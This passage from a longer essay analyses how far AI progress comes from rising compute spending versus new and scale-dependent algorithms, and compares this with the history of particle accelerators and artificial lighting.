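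The cost of the largest training runs has risen more than a hundredfold. GPT-3 cost single-digit millions of dollars, according to *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). OpenAI put the cost of GPT-4 at about $100 million. At the discounted 2023 cloud prices Lohn used, Grok 4's compute would have cost about $1.2 billion, though newer chips should have lowered that somewhat.

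Most of the growth in compute comes from higher spending. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers 500 systems built between 2019 and 2025. Their performance doubled every nine months, or 1.33 times a year, while their hardware cost doubled once a year. Larger budgets therefore account for about three-quarters of the growth in performance, and the rest came from price-performance, which improved about 26% a year.

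Spending probably accounts for a higher share of the growth in training compute. Fivefold growth a year is 2.3 doublings, and if price-performance contributes a third of a doubling, spending contributes the other two, or about 86%. Some of that money paid for longer training runs. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, its director Jaime Sevilla and his colleague Yafah Edelman estimated that training compute would have grown only 2.5 to 3 times a year if runs had not lengthened. They expected growth to slow because developers don't want to wait much longer than a few months for a model.

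The supply of chips is growing more slowly than training compute. The computing power sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Worldwide capacity had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100 chips by January 2026 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 the chipmaker Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equal to another 2 million H100s, double the quarter before (Epoch AI, *AI scaling*). Developers are also concentrating chips in fewer places. The largest data centre had the computing power of 80,000 H100s in August 2024, and the record has doubled about every seven months since, by Epoch AI's count. Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has reached the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s at a capital cost of $35 billion.

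The best-known figures are for capital spending by the big technology companies. Fortune's October 2026 article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* put 2026 plans at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total, up to $740 billion, is about 80% more than the roughly $410 billion that Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026) gives for the same four companies in 2025.

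These sums are a poor measure of spending on improving models. They cover buildings and power supplies as well as chips, and many of the chips run models for users or serve ordinary cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, including what they used to serve their own users. A single laboratory's accounts give a closer measure. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, but this total also combines training with serving.

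Spending may not keep growing at this rate. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed that five big companies' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. A later section discusses what would happen if spending growth slowed.

### Forecasting from straight lines

People who credit AI progress to spending on scale often argue that forecasters who extrapolated compute trends have done better than those who judged whether current ideas were running out.

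In *AI and Compute*, a CSET report, Lohn and Musser (2022) noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times the compute of AlexNet, and wrote that such growth "cannot be sustained for long". They projected that it would become unaffordable before the end of the decade even if compute per dollar doubled every two years. A factor of 600,000 in eight years is about 5.3 times a year. Epoch AI estimates about 5 times a year since 2020, so growth has hardly slowed so far.

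In 2023 Lohn saw signs of a slowdown because the gaps between OpenAI's main models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then to 1,000. GPT-5 followed GPT-4 after about 880 days, and GPT-6 Astra was out by September 2026, about 13 months after GPT-5.

Gwern made the same complaint about AI researchers in 2020. Most had not expected GPT-3, while decades earlier the roboticist Hans Moravec had used projections of computing power to predict that the first systems approaching human ability would appear in the 2020s. Sevilla and Edelman deliberately use what they call "the straight line approach." In their 2025 conversation, one of them would "not be that surprised" if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, within five years. About a year later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof of the hypothesis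 produced with Claude, as Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

These cases are striking, but there are only a handful, and their advocates picked them afterward. A fair test would score many dated forecasts of both kinds. The Riemann remark was also a loose expectation that nobody calculated from a compute trend. The scaling law predicts loss, but not which abilities will appear or when. Gwern asked whether anyone had predicted, in numbers, that GPT-3's new abilities would appear at its size, and answered, "Not that I know of."

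The newest model does not always use the most compute. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier, because OpenAI focused on further training of a smaller model. A chart of record training runs would therefore not include GPT-5.

The physicist Antoine Tilloy (2026) makes the current form of the argument in *The short age of dragon riders*. He calls computing power "the only bottleneck" and expects two more generations of improvement "without doing anything new", because the chips already exist. But his confidence depends partly on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, which makes developers less dependent on the limited supply of human text. That technique became central to leading models only in about 2024. Tilloy treats it as part of the existing approach, while someone who attributes progress to a succession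 of new methods would count it as a recent one.

### Do the returns run out?

The main objection follows from the scaling law. If each equal step in performance costs ten times as much as the last, the money will run out before the possible gains do.

The GPT-4 report plotted how often models of different sizes solved 23 short programming problems, and Lohn converted the compute on that chart into dollars. A model that cost $10 million to train would write a correct program about 64% of the time, a $100 million model about 74%, a $1 billion model about 80%, and a $1 trillion model about 91%. Running costs grow roughly with the square root of training costs, so a model that costs 100 times as much to train costs about ten times as much to use.

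The forecast has not held up. On Lohn's curve, a score of 94.4% would cost more than a quadrillion dollars, but programmers had already reached it in 2023 by changing how they used GPT-4. In June 2024 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92% on the full set of problems, which was harder for GPT-4 than Lohn's 23. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The problems had been public for years, so some of the gain may come from models having seen them. The rest must come from better data, better training and cheaper compute, which the curve leaves out because it was drawn for one method at one time.

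So the fear that money would run out was premature, but partly because of software progress, which counts against crediting spending alone. The fear is still justified over a longer period. If compute grows fivefold a year and operations per dollar rise 26% a year, the cost of the largest run rises about fourfold a year. Starting from $1 billion in 2025, it would pass $1 trillion in 2030.

Defenders of scaling reply that loss is the wrong measure, because small reductions in it have brought large gains in useful ability. Gwern's example is the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He estimated that loss fell by about half, but he compared a figure in bits with one in nats, a unit about 1.44 times as large. In nats, loss fell by about a quarter, from about 2.30 to 1.73, though the two figures come from different test texts. The correction strengthens his argument, since an even smaller reduction in loss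 accompanied the new ability to learn from examples.

Gwern's explanation is that a model first learns the easy parts of prediction, such as letter frequencies and spelling, which quickly remove a great deal of error. Later gains depend on grammar, then on facts, and then on following an argument or keeping track of who is alive in a story, and each of these affects very few words. For example, using "he" and "she" correctly lowers the average error by less than 0.02 bits per character. People predict English at about 0.7 bits per character, and he thinks a model acquires most of what we call intelligence in the last stretch before it reaches that level.

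A simpler mechanism, described in the first section, applies when an answer counts only if every piece of it is right. In Lohn's multiplication example, a model that improves from 80% to 95% accuracy on each digit goes from getting 11% of ten-digit answers right to getting 60% right. A modest improvement in each step can make a useless tool usable, and many valuable tasks have far more than ten steps.

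Not everyone accepted that lower loss would lead to reasoning. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, an early sceptic expected bigger models to produce more text that sounds like abstract reasoning, and thought that "little will come of it". Models now prove open theorems, which contradicts that forecast. But their developers used reinforcement learning to train them to reason, as well as training them to predict text, so their success does not show that lower loss alone would have been enough.

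## The case that new methods pay off only when scaled up

People who credit methods and people who credit spending often treat the two as separate contributions to one total. A third group thinks methods and spending multiply each other. A better method makes a large training run worth paying for, and a large run makes the better method more valuable. Some of them claim only that this happens through company budgets. Others make the stronger claim that the most important methods are scale-dependent improvements, whose compute-equivalent gain grows with the size of the run.

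### Savings that go into the next run

Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls an efficiency gain a "compute multiplier" in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). If a $10 million model solves 40% of a set of coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%, a multiplier of 2 lets a developer reach 40% for $5 million and 60% for $50 million. According to Amodei, every leading company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and very occasionally one of about 10.

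Amodei reports that companies usually spend more on training after such a discovery instead of keeping the savings. A more capable model is worth so much to them that they put the whole saving into training a better one, and only their finances limit how much they spend.

Larger budgets also raise the reward for finding new methods. A method with a multiplier of 2, meaning it makes compute go twice as far, saves $5 million on a $10 million run and $500 million on a $1 billion run. This holds even if the multiplier is the same at every scale. In Amodei's example it is 2 at both ends of the scale, so the whole line on a chart of capability against compute shifts left and keeps its slope.

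Amodei guessed that all these multipliers together were worth about 4× a year, up from the 1.68× his team estimated in 2020. Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who forecasts a sudden takeoff, doubts the higher figure. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he credits improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer, with perhaps a factor of ten in total, and suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice.

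In one of Byrnes's examples, a laboratory uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, and delays in the connections between them lower the figure to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. The company might record a 1.5× multiplier, but an outsider sees only more chips running at 60%. Anyone who multiplies the growth in chips by the 1.5× has counted the same gain twice. Byrnes admits he has never trained a language model, and Amodei's 4× was a guess about the rate in 2025, not an average over the Transformer's whole history. But the example shows how hard it is to separate the two inputs, even from inside a company.

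### A new method where the old one stalls

Scott Alexander applies similar reasoning to the timing of new methods in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He is replying to people who think human-level AI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He argues that new paradigms were useful in the past because they let scaling continue once the old one no longer turned extra scale into results efficiently. Language models still improve with scale, so the leading laboratories have no reason to risk money on a replacement. If the returns ran out, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories tried existing proposals, after which scaling would resume where it had stopped, at the same rate.

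In the replacement model described earlier, new devices arrive on a fixed schedule, and performance stalls if one fails to appear. In Alexander's account, a stall leads to the successor because it gives laboratories a reason to look for one. If so, a forecaster could extend the current trend without knowing whether language models can sustain it throughout.

At least one method clearly existed before anyone needed it. Multi-query attention, published in 2019, reduces the memory that a Transformer's attention step uses. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, points out that researchers first tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its benefits were not obvious. As models grew, memory became a bottleneck, and developers of several large models adopted the method.

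The adoption of reasoning models contradicts Alexander's claim that laboratories avoid new methods while the old ones work, but it supports his conclusion that the trend continues. Amodei writes that in 2024 a company could get huge gains by raising its spending on this new stage of training from $100,000 to $1 million. At that price, a laboratory could try the new method even if its old ones still worked.

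Alexander gives no evidence for the two claims his forecast most depends on, that a suitable successor will be ready and that the search will take only months. Progress could also be faster than he forecasts. He notes that most of the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that the chips for a new method already exist. If a new method could use all of them at once, performance might jump above the old trend instead of continuing along it.

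### Testing the inventions one at a time

The best evidence for the stronger claim comes from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, whose scaling exponent appeared in the previous section. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given result 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and wanted to know which inventions were responsible.

They began with ablations, which means removing one component from a model and measuring how much more compute it then needs. Their model was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on C4, a public collection of web text. They compared how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them reached.

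The largest gain, 1.87×, came from changing where the network normalises its internal numbers, a step that keeps training stable. Modern Transformers do this before each block of calculations, while the first ones did it afterwards. Using the AdamW optimiser instead of the older SGD gave 1.67×. Rotary encoding, a newer way of marking each token's position, gave 1.44×, and a newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies) gave 1.17×. Changing the schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment, made less than 5% difference.

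Researchers usually multiply such gains together, but this turned out to overstate the total. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains between an LSTM and a modern Transformer and got 21.7×, but when they compared the two complete models, the gain was 7.9×. Multiplying the gains from four changes that separate a 2017-style Transformer from a modern one gave 3.55×, but the changes together gave only 1.33×.

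Their explanation is that the parts of a design suit one another. They compare it to putting a Model T engine into a new car. The old engine may run worse there than in the Model T because the other parts don't fit it, so the swap would overstate how much better the modern engine is. The size of the shortfall depends on the measurement. The 7.9× and 1.33× come from curves fitted to models of many sizes, and using individual training runs instead changes them to 5.9× and 2.7×. The combined gain is smaller than the product in either case.

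Gundlach and colleagues then included rough figures from other studies for changes they had not tested: 3× for better datasets, 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The combined figure was 7.9 × 3 × 1.6 × 2, or about 76×. The estimate they were trying to explain was about 290 times larger.

### A gap that grows with compute

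They next trained each design at many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and from 1.6 million to 20.5 million for the LSTMs. They trained each model on 40 tokens of text per parameter and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. The final experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia V100 chips. For each design they fitted the scaling law with the same floor of 1.9 as in the previous section. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the 2017-style Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The switch from LSTM to Transformer raised the exponent substantially, but the inventions since 2017 barely changed it.

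When two designs have different exponents, the compute-equivalent gain grows with the size of the run. Setting the two excess losses equal gives the compute that an LSTM would need to match a Transformer trained with compute C. Dividing that by C gives the gain:

gain(C) = k × C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ k × C^0.39,

where k is a constant. Every time the Transformer's compute rises tenfold, its advantage over the LSTM grows about 2.4 times, and a thousandfold rise makes the advantage about 15 times larger. In the paper the gap widens from 7.9× at around 10^15 FLOP to 29× and then about 77×.

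These results support only part of Alexander's account. The LSTM never hit a ceiling in these experiments. Its loss kept falling in the regular way, but each further reduction cost more than it did with a Transformer. The penalty for staying with the LSTM would have been modest for a laboratory with a small budget but enormous for one with a very large budget.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they use as the typical budget in 2023, to see how much of the 22,000× they could explain.

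| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The total is equivalent to about 2.1× a year, and it leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. (Earlier versions of the paper gave larger figures, which some commentaries still quote. The abstract on the site of the ICML conference, where Gundlach and colleagues presented it in 2026, has a total of 6,930×, and some articles use a rate of 2.23× a year.)

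The second row comes from a calculation, not an experiment. The team assumed that DeepMind's fitted formula for loss was correct and worked out how much compute a developer would waste at each compute budget by following Kaplan's advice on dividing it between parameters and text. The estimated penalty is about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4× at 10^22 and 18× at 10^24.

Byrnes thinks this helps explain why the mistake survived until 2022. It cost developers little until their runs became very large, and finding it took many expensive runs. In this case, spending made an invention both more valuable and easier to find.

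### The rate of progress depends on the comparison

If the gain from a method grows with compute, the measured rate of software progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. Byrnes gives an example. Suppose the Transformer is N times more efficient than the LSTM at 2018 scale and 10N times more efficient at 2025 scale. Developers switch to it in 2018, then train larger and larger Transformers for seven years without changing anything else. Measured against the LSTM, software improves another tenfold over those seven years, or about 39% a year, although the software itself has not changed.

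Gundlach and colleagues use fitted numbers to imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with exponentially growing compute. The models' efficiency relative to the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the rate of progress measured against that baseline is zero.

If compute grows by a factor of g each year, the advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of g^0.39, so g = 3.5 gives the 63% annual gain. If compute stopped growing, that gain would fall to zero. A researcher could therefore continue to measure rapid progress against the LSTM for as long as budgets kept rising, even if no laboratory improved on its methods from the year before.

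This weakens the first section's identity for effective compute, which treats software as a separate factor. In this example, the software factor rises only because spending does. Ho and colleagues, who created the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, describe the two cases as a line that shifts and a line that changes slope. To tell them apart, they would need to know how much capability had improved at several fixed compute budgets of very different sizes.

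A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that the 22,000× estimate might not make this mistake, because it drew on many models of different dates and sizes. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the method should find no progress. That is right in principle, but the commenter also noted that the later models in the data were mostly the larger ones, which makes it hard for any statistical method to separate the effect of time from that of compute.

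Both of the other camps can cite the 352× as evidence. Those who believe in a succession of methods can point out that one invention accounts for 72% of the doublings. Those who credit spending can argue that 352× is about eight and a half doublings, that at most three of them were visible on the smallest runs, and that the rest appeared only because companies paid for more compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at a budget of 10^16 FLOP, algorithmic progress might amount to only about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would deliver in ten years.

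### How much can small experiments show?

No one has measured the 352× figure. Anson Ho, who led the study behind the 22,000× estimate, accepts that scale dependence is plausible. But in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he calls it "heroically extrapolating" to go from runs below 10^18 FLOP (below 10^17 for LSTMs) to frontier budgets 100,000 times larger. The largest Transformer in the scaling runs had about 1/6,000 as many parameters as GPT-3. Ho adds that scale dependence might itself depend on scale, so the lines may not stay straight.

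To test how much the slopes matter, Gundlach and colleagues kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP and changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. The estimated total then ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Without fixing the loss at a measured point, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounted for most of the doublings throughout, so their ranking is more reliable than the total, which could easily be too high or too low by a factor of ten.

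The fitted lines match the data very closely, so the main risk is that the LSTMs were badly tuned. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. The team did try a two-layer LSTM, which performed worse than the one-layer version at every size. But researchers long believed that Transformers trained much worse with SGD than with newer optimisers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap. If better settings exist for large LSTMs, they would shrink the 352× figure. A direct check would mean training an LSTM with about 10^22 FLOP, which no company has a commercial reason to do. A run at 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP would still remove much of the doubt.

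Other evidence suggests that the paper understates scale dependence by treating the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a fixed 2×. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites one study that found a gain of about 7× at 10^22 FLOP and another that found about 20× at 10^20. In both, the gain kept growing with compute. If so, the zero rate of progress in the earlier example would be too low, because the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over ordinary Transformers would increase as budgets grew.

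Josephson's team at the University of Chicago had reached a similar conclusion with a different method a few months before the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. They sorted published inventions into those that help at any scale and those that need a great deal of compute, then tested several on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three that help at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5×. They put the Transformer in the second group and cite gains of 10–50× for it at large scale. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative historical gain to methods in that group.

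This support is weaker than it seems, because the team relied partly on the literature for its classification and did not train models at several scales. Josephson also writes that such methods often bring little or no benefit on small models, but Gundlach and colleagues found that a modern Transformer had a 7.9× advantage over an LSTM on tiny runs. If that is right, nobody needed a huge budget to notice that the Transformer was better, though its advantage was far larger at scale.

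### Data and later stages of training

Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data and covered inventions only through 2023, before reasoning models. Both omissions matter because data and later training may not follow the same pattern as the Transformer.

Better data can make small models much better. Byrnes describes nanochat, a small language model that cost $73 to train in 2026 and matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the price fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes's rough guess is that cheaper hardware accounts for 6× of this, better learning algorithms for 5×, engineering for 2.5× and better data for 8×. If the hardware figure is about right, software improvements made after the switch to the Transformer cut the cost of reaching this fixed, fairly low level of ability about 100-fold.

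Better data may also help small runs more than large ones. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by Forethought, found that filtering out poor text improves models trained with little compute, but that the benefit shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Ho raised a further objection in February 2026: models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent methods can't easily explain that, because their gains grow only when compute does. Ho thinks better data is the likelier cause.

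Forethought expects reinforcement learning, the main method behind reasoning models, to depend strongly on scale, but has no clean measurement of the effect. A model learns from its successes, and a small model may have none to learn from on hard problems. Small models also seem to stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. The effect would be harder to measure than it is for loss, because reinforcement learning comes after several other training stages, each of which can change the result.

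### Did laboratories look only for methods that suit large runs?

Even if the experiments are right about the past, there is more than one explanation for the pattern. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out two formulas for how AI capability C depends on software A and training compute T. The usual assumption is that they simply multiply:

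C = A × T.

Their example of an extreme scale-dependent case is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. Better software then helps only until A reaches T. After that, a developer needs more compute before any further improvement in software has an effect. With invented figures:

| Software, A | Compute, T | C if they multiply | C in the scale-dependent case |
|---|---|---|---|
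| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 100 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 400 | 160,000 | 160,000 |

In the third row, software is four times better than in the second, but the scale-dependent formula gives no gain. In the fourth, the developer has quadrupled compute, and capability rises 16-fold because the unused software improvement now takes effect. An observer who saw only the first and last rows could not tell which formula was correct. Most of the historical evidence on AI has the same limitation, because software and compute have grown together.

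Cunningham and colleagues write that the experiments show "conclusively" that the simple formula is wrong. That claim is too strong for results that depend on such a long extrapolation, although the simple formula does fail within the range that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

They also offer a different explanation for the pattern, which economists call directed technical change. Inventors look for whatever current conditions reward. Budgets were growing fast, so laboratories looked for methods that would work well on the next, larger run. They had little reason to look for methods that needed far more compute than they would soon have, and couldn't have tested them anyway. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. If this explanation is right, scale dependence reflects what researchers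 were looking for and is not a general property of good algorithms.

Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100× at small scale, but their list may leave out methods that help only small runs. It consists of well-known innovations in language models, many of which are standard in today's large ones, and a method that helped only small runs would probably have dropped out of use. The low figure therefore may not show that few such methods exist, even though university researchers had small budgets throughout the period and every reason to find them.

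The nanoGPT speedrun, the contest with fixed hardware described earlier, is a better test because every contestant had to look for methods that worked on a small run. They found a 15-fold speed-up in under a year, partly through a new optimiser called Muon, which came too late for Gundlach and colleagues to include. Some of the speed-up came from fixing a slow starting point, and one contest on a small model isn't conclusive, but it suggests that researchers can find large gains at small scale when they have a reason to look for them.

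Forethought describes a third possibility, in which more compute keeps opening up new groups of methods. A method that gives a 3× gain today might give 100× on a much larger run, which would be hard to miss. Even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's budgets, since it might be 100 times better, compared with 1,000 times for a good one. If discovery works this way, someone would have found the Transformer within a few years even if its inventors had missed it in 2017, provided that companies had kept paying for larger runs.

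## Accelerators, lighting and computing: what drove the curves

We can't separate the effects of new methods and bigger budgets using AI's history alone, but accelerators, lamps and computers have longer histories. Each went through several changes of method, and people recorded the costs, so we can ask how much of the improvement came from spending more.

### Accelerators: one machine after another

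The American physicist Stanley Livingston, who built the first cyclotron in the early 1930s, charted the progress of accelerators in a 1954 book. According to Symmetry's *Livingston plot*, he noted that new machines raised the energy record tenfold every six years. The blogger beamjockey, in *A New Dot on the Livingston Curve*, quotes his 1962 textbook, which describes the envelope of the points on a logarithmic scale as "remarkably close to a straight line". Physicists have updated the chart ever since.

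Physicists measure a particle's energy in electronvolts (eV), one of which is the energy an electron gains by crossing one volt. A GeV is a billion electronvolts and a TeV is a trillion. Experimenters care about the energy available in a collision, which depends on the target. When a beam of E GeV hits a proton at rest, most of the energy carries the debris forward, and only about √(2E) GeV goes into the collision. Two such beams meeting head-on make 2E GeV available. In *Modern and Future Colliders*, Shiltsev and Zimmermann (2020) calculate that 7,000 GeV protons produce collisions of about 120 GeV against a stationary target and 14,000 GeV against each other. To put all machines on one scale, Livingston charts usually plot a collider at the beam energy a stationary-target machine would need to match its collision energy.

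The earliest accelerators pushed a particle once across a large voltage. The best of these electrostatic machines, the Van de Graaff generator, reached about 10 million eV. Panofsky and Breidenbach (1998), in *Accelerators and Detectors*, give that as the practical limit, because the equipment cannot hold much higher voltages.

The cyclotron uses a magnet to bend particles into a spiral, so that the same modest voltage can push them each time they cross a gap. Well below the speed of light, a particle takes the same time to complete a lap whatever its energy, so the pushes stay in step. As the particles approach the speed of light, relativity makes each lap take longer, and they fall out of step. Electrons reach this point at fairly low energies, so physicists accelerated them with a different machine, the betatron. Betatrons reached a limit of about 300 million eV because circling electrons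 radiate energy away, and the loss per lap rises with the fourth power of their energy.

In the mid-1940s Edwin McMillan and Vladimir Veksler independently found that a bunch of particles can keep itself in step with the accelerating voltage, which made the synchrotron possible. A synchrotron's magnetic field rises as the particles speed up, keeping them at a fixed radius, so a narrow ring of magnets can replace a solid disc. A few years later physicists learned to focus the beam far more tightly, which made the magnets smaller and cheaper. The energy of a proton synchrotron still depends on the strength of its magnets and the size of its ring, and ordinary iron magnets saturate at about 2 tesla. Superconducting magnets raised the field to about 4.5 tesla at the Tevatron and above 8 at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC).

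Colliders began operating in the 1960s. In 1971 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, opened one with two beams of 31 GeV each. A single beam hitting a stationary target would have needed about 2,000 GeV to reach the same collision energy. Much of the later rise on the Livingston chart came from colliding two beams instead of using a stationary target.

The sequence fits the succession view very well. Panofsky wrote in *Needs versus means in high-energy physics* (1980) that every accelerator technology eventually saturates and a new idea then extends the frontier. He put the growth in energy at tenfold every seven years since the early 1930s. In *High Energy Colliders*, Palmer and Gallardo trace the proton record from 10^5 eV in 1930 to 10^15 eV at the Tevatron in 1988 and draw a trend line of about 33-fold a decade, or 42% a year.

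New kinds of machine produced no large jumps in performance. In *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2019), AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies to help forecast AI, found no jump worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate in beam energy, collision energy or the Lorentz factor, which expresses how close the particles come to the speed of light. That is a loose test for a trend this steep. On Palmer and Gallardo's line, a machine could beat the previous record by a factor of 20 and still be less than ten years ahead of the trend.

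Growth was also uneven. In AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger judged by eye that growth in the energy record slowed for about five years from 1935 and about 20 years from 1960, but never stopped.

### How much of the energy did money buy?

Equivalent beam energy rose by a factor of about 10^12 from the 1930 accelerator to the LHC, while the cost of the leading machine rose by a factor of 10^6, from a few thousand dollars to a few billion. Palmer and Gallardo credit the remaining factor of 10^6 to new ideas, so on a logarithmic scale money and ideas each account for half of the gain.

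The split between spending and ideas depends on the measure. The 1930 machine's protons had about 50,000 eV available in a collision with a proton at rest, and the LHC's collisions have 14 TeV, so collision energy rose about 280 million-fold. A millionfold rise in spending accounts for about 70% of that on a logarithmic scale, and ideas account for only the remaining 280-fold.

Spending's share of the gain also depends on the dates compared. *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018) compares the LHC with a CERN synchrotron that opened in 1959. After inflation, the cost per GeV of collision energy fell 200-fold, from 60 million Swiss francs to 0.3 million. The older machine's collisions reached about 7 GeV, so collision energy rose about 2,000-fold while total cost rose only tenfold. Spending therefore accounts for about 30% of the gain between the two machines on a log scale. The LHC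 cost less than it otherwise would have because it reused an existing tunnel, but the comparison still suggests that most of the growth in budgets came before 1960, as accelerators grew from benchtop devices into national facilities.

New methods made high-energy collisions far cheaper than Enrico Fermi forecast. In a 1954 talk, he used the Livingston curve to predict that physicists could build an accelerator circling the Earth in 1994 for $170 billion, according to *The International Linear Collider* (2007). The accelerator's beam would have produced collisions of about 3 TeV. The LHC passed that energy in 2010 with a ring 27 kilometres around, and *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators* (Shiltsev, 2014) puts its full cost at $7–11 billion in 2014 money. Fermi extended the energy trend sensibly, but he based his cost estimate on the machines of his day, before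 colliders and superconducting magnets.

Shiltsev also fitted a formula to 17 large accelerators that governments had built or carefully costed. For a machine with superconducting magnets, the cost in billions of 2014 dollars is

cost = 2√(L / 10 km) + 2√(E / 1 TeV) + 2√(P / 100 MW),

where L is the length of tunnel, E the collision energy and P the electrical power. The formula matches the known costs to within about 30%. A 100 TeV collider with 100 kilometres of tunnel and 400 megawatts of power comes to 6.3 + 20 + 4, or about $30 billion.

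Magnet cost grows with the square root of energy, so quadrupling the energy only doubles the cost. But the total still has to be affordable. Shiltsev estimated that the world spends about $3 billion a year on particle physics. Spending a third of that on one new machine for ten years would pay for a collider costing about $10 billion. *Ultimate Colliders* (2023) suggests that the chance of approval falls with the square or cube of the cost, so doubling the cost would make approval four to eight times less likely. The exponent is a guess based on the spread of house prices.

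The United States tested the limit with the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, which would have reached 40 TeV. Its price rose from a little over $4 billion, as AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) recounts, to nearly $12 billion by 1993. Congress cancelled the project that October, after spending about $2 billion. Michael Riordan, a historian of the project, recalls Wolfgang Panofsky wondering afterwards whether it had been "a bridge too far" for American physics.

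Palmer and Gallardo point out that the Super Collider, if finished on time, would have been about ten years ahead of the trend, which is the threshold AI Impacts used to identify a discontinuity. It relied on superconducting magnets, which the Tevatron was already using, so a larger budget for a known method could have produced the biggest jump on the chart. Congress refused to fund the machine, which is partly why the record stayed smooth.

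Progress in collision energy then slowed. Energy had grown tenfold per decade until the early 1990s, according to Shiltsev and Zimmermann. In 2015, 28 years after the Tevatron opened, the LHC reached 13 TeV, about seven times the Tevatron's energy. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken about eight years. Shiltsev's *High-energy Particle Colliders* (2014) counts nine working colliders in the early 1990s and five in the early 2010s.

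The LHC still holds the record. In June 2026 it shut down for four years of work that will increase the number of collisions (Digital Journal, *World's largest particle smasher halts for upgrade*, 2026). A month earlier, CERN's governing council adopted a plan for a 91-kilometre successor. The new machine would begin with precise studies of electrons and positrons, and a proton collider with more than twice the Super Collider's energy might follow (Canelli, *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, 2026). CERN has not secured the money, which Feresin puts at $19 billion (*Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*, 2026).

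Money ran short partly because no cheaper method arrived. Physicists have accelerated particles at 30–100 GeV per metre using waves in plasma, an electrically charged gas, but only over distances of centimetres to a metre. Shiltsev expects that a large plasma collider would be unaffordable unless its components became more than ten times cheaper. In terms of the replacement model, the next device is late, and improving the old one costs more than governments are willing to pay.

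### Lighting: a measure that money cannot raise

In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), the economist William Nordhaus reconstructed the efficiency and price of artificial light from prehistory onwards. He measured efficiency in lumens per watt, the visible light a lamp gives for each unit of power it consumes. He measured price as the hours an average worker must work to buy 1,000 lumen-hours, which is slightly more light than a 60-watt filament bulb gives in an hour.

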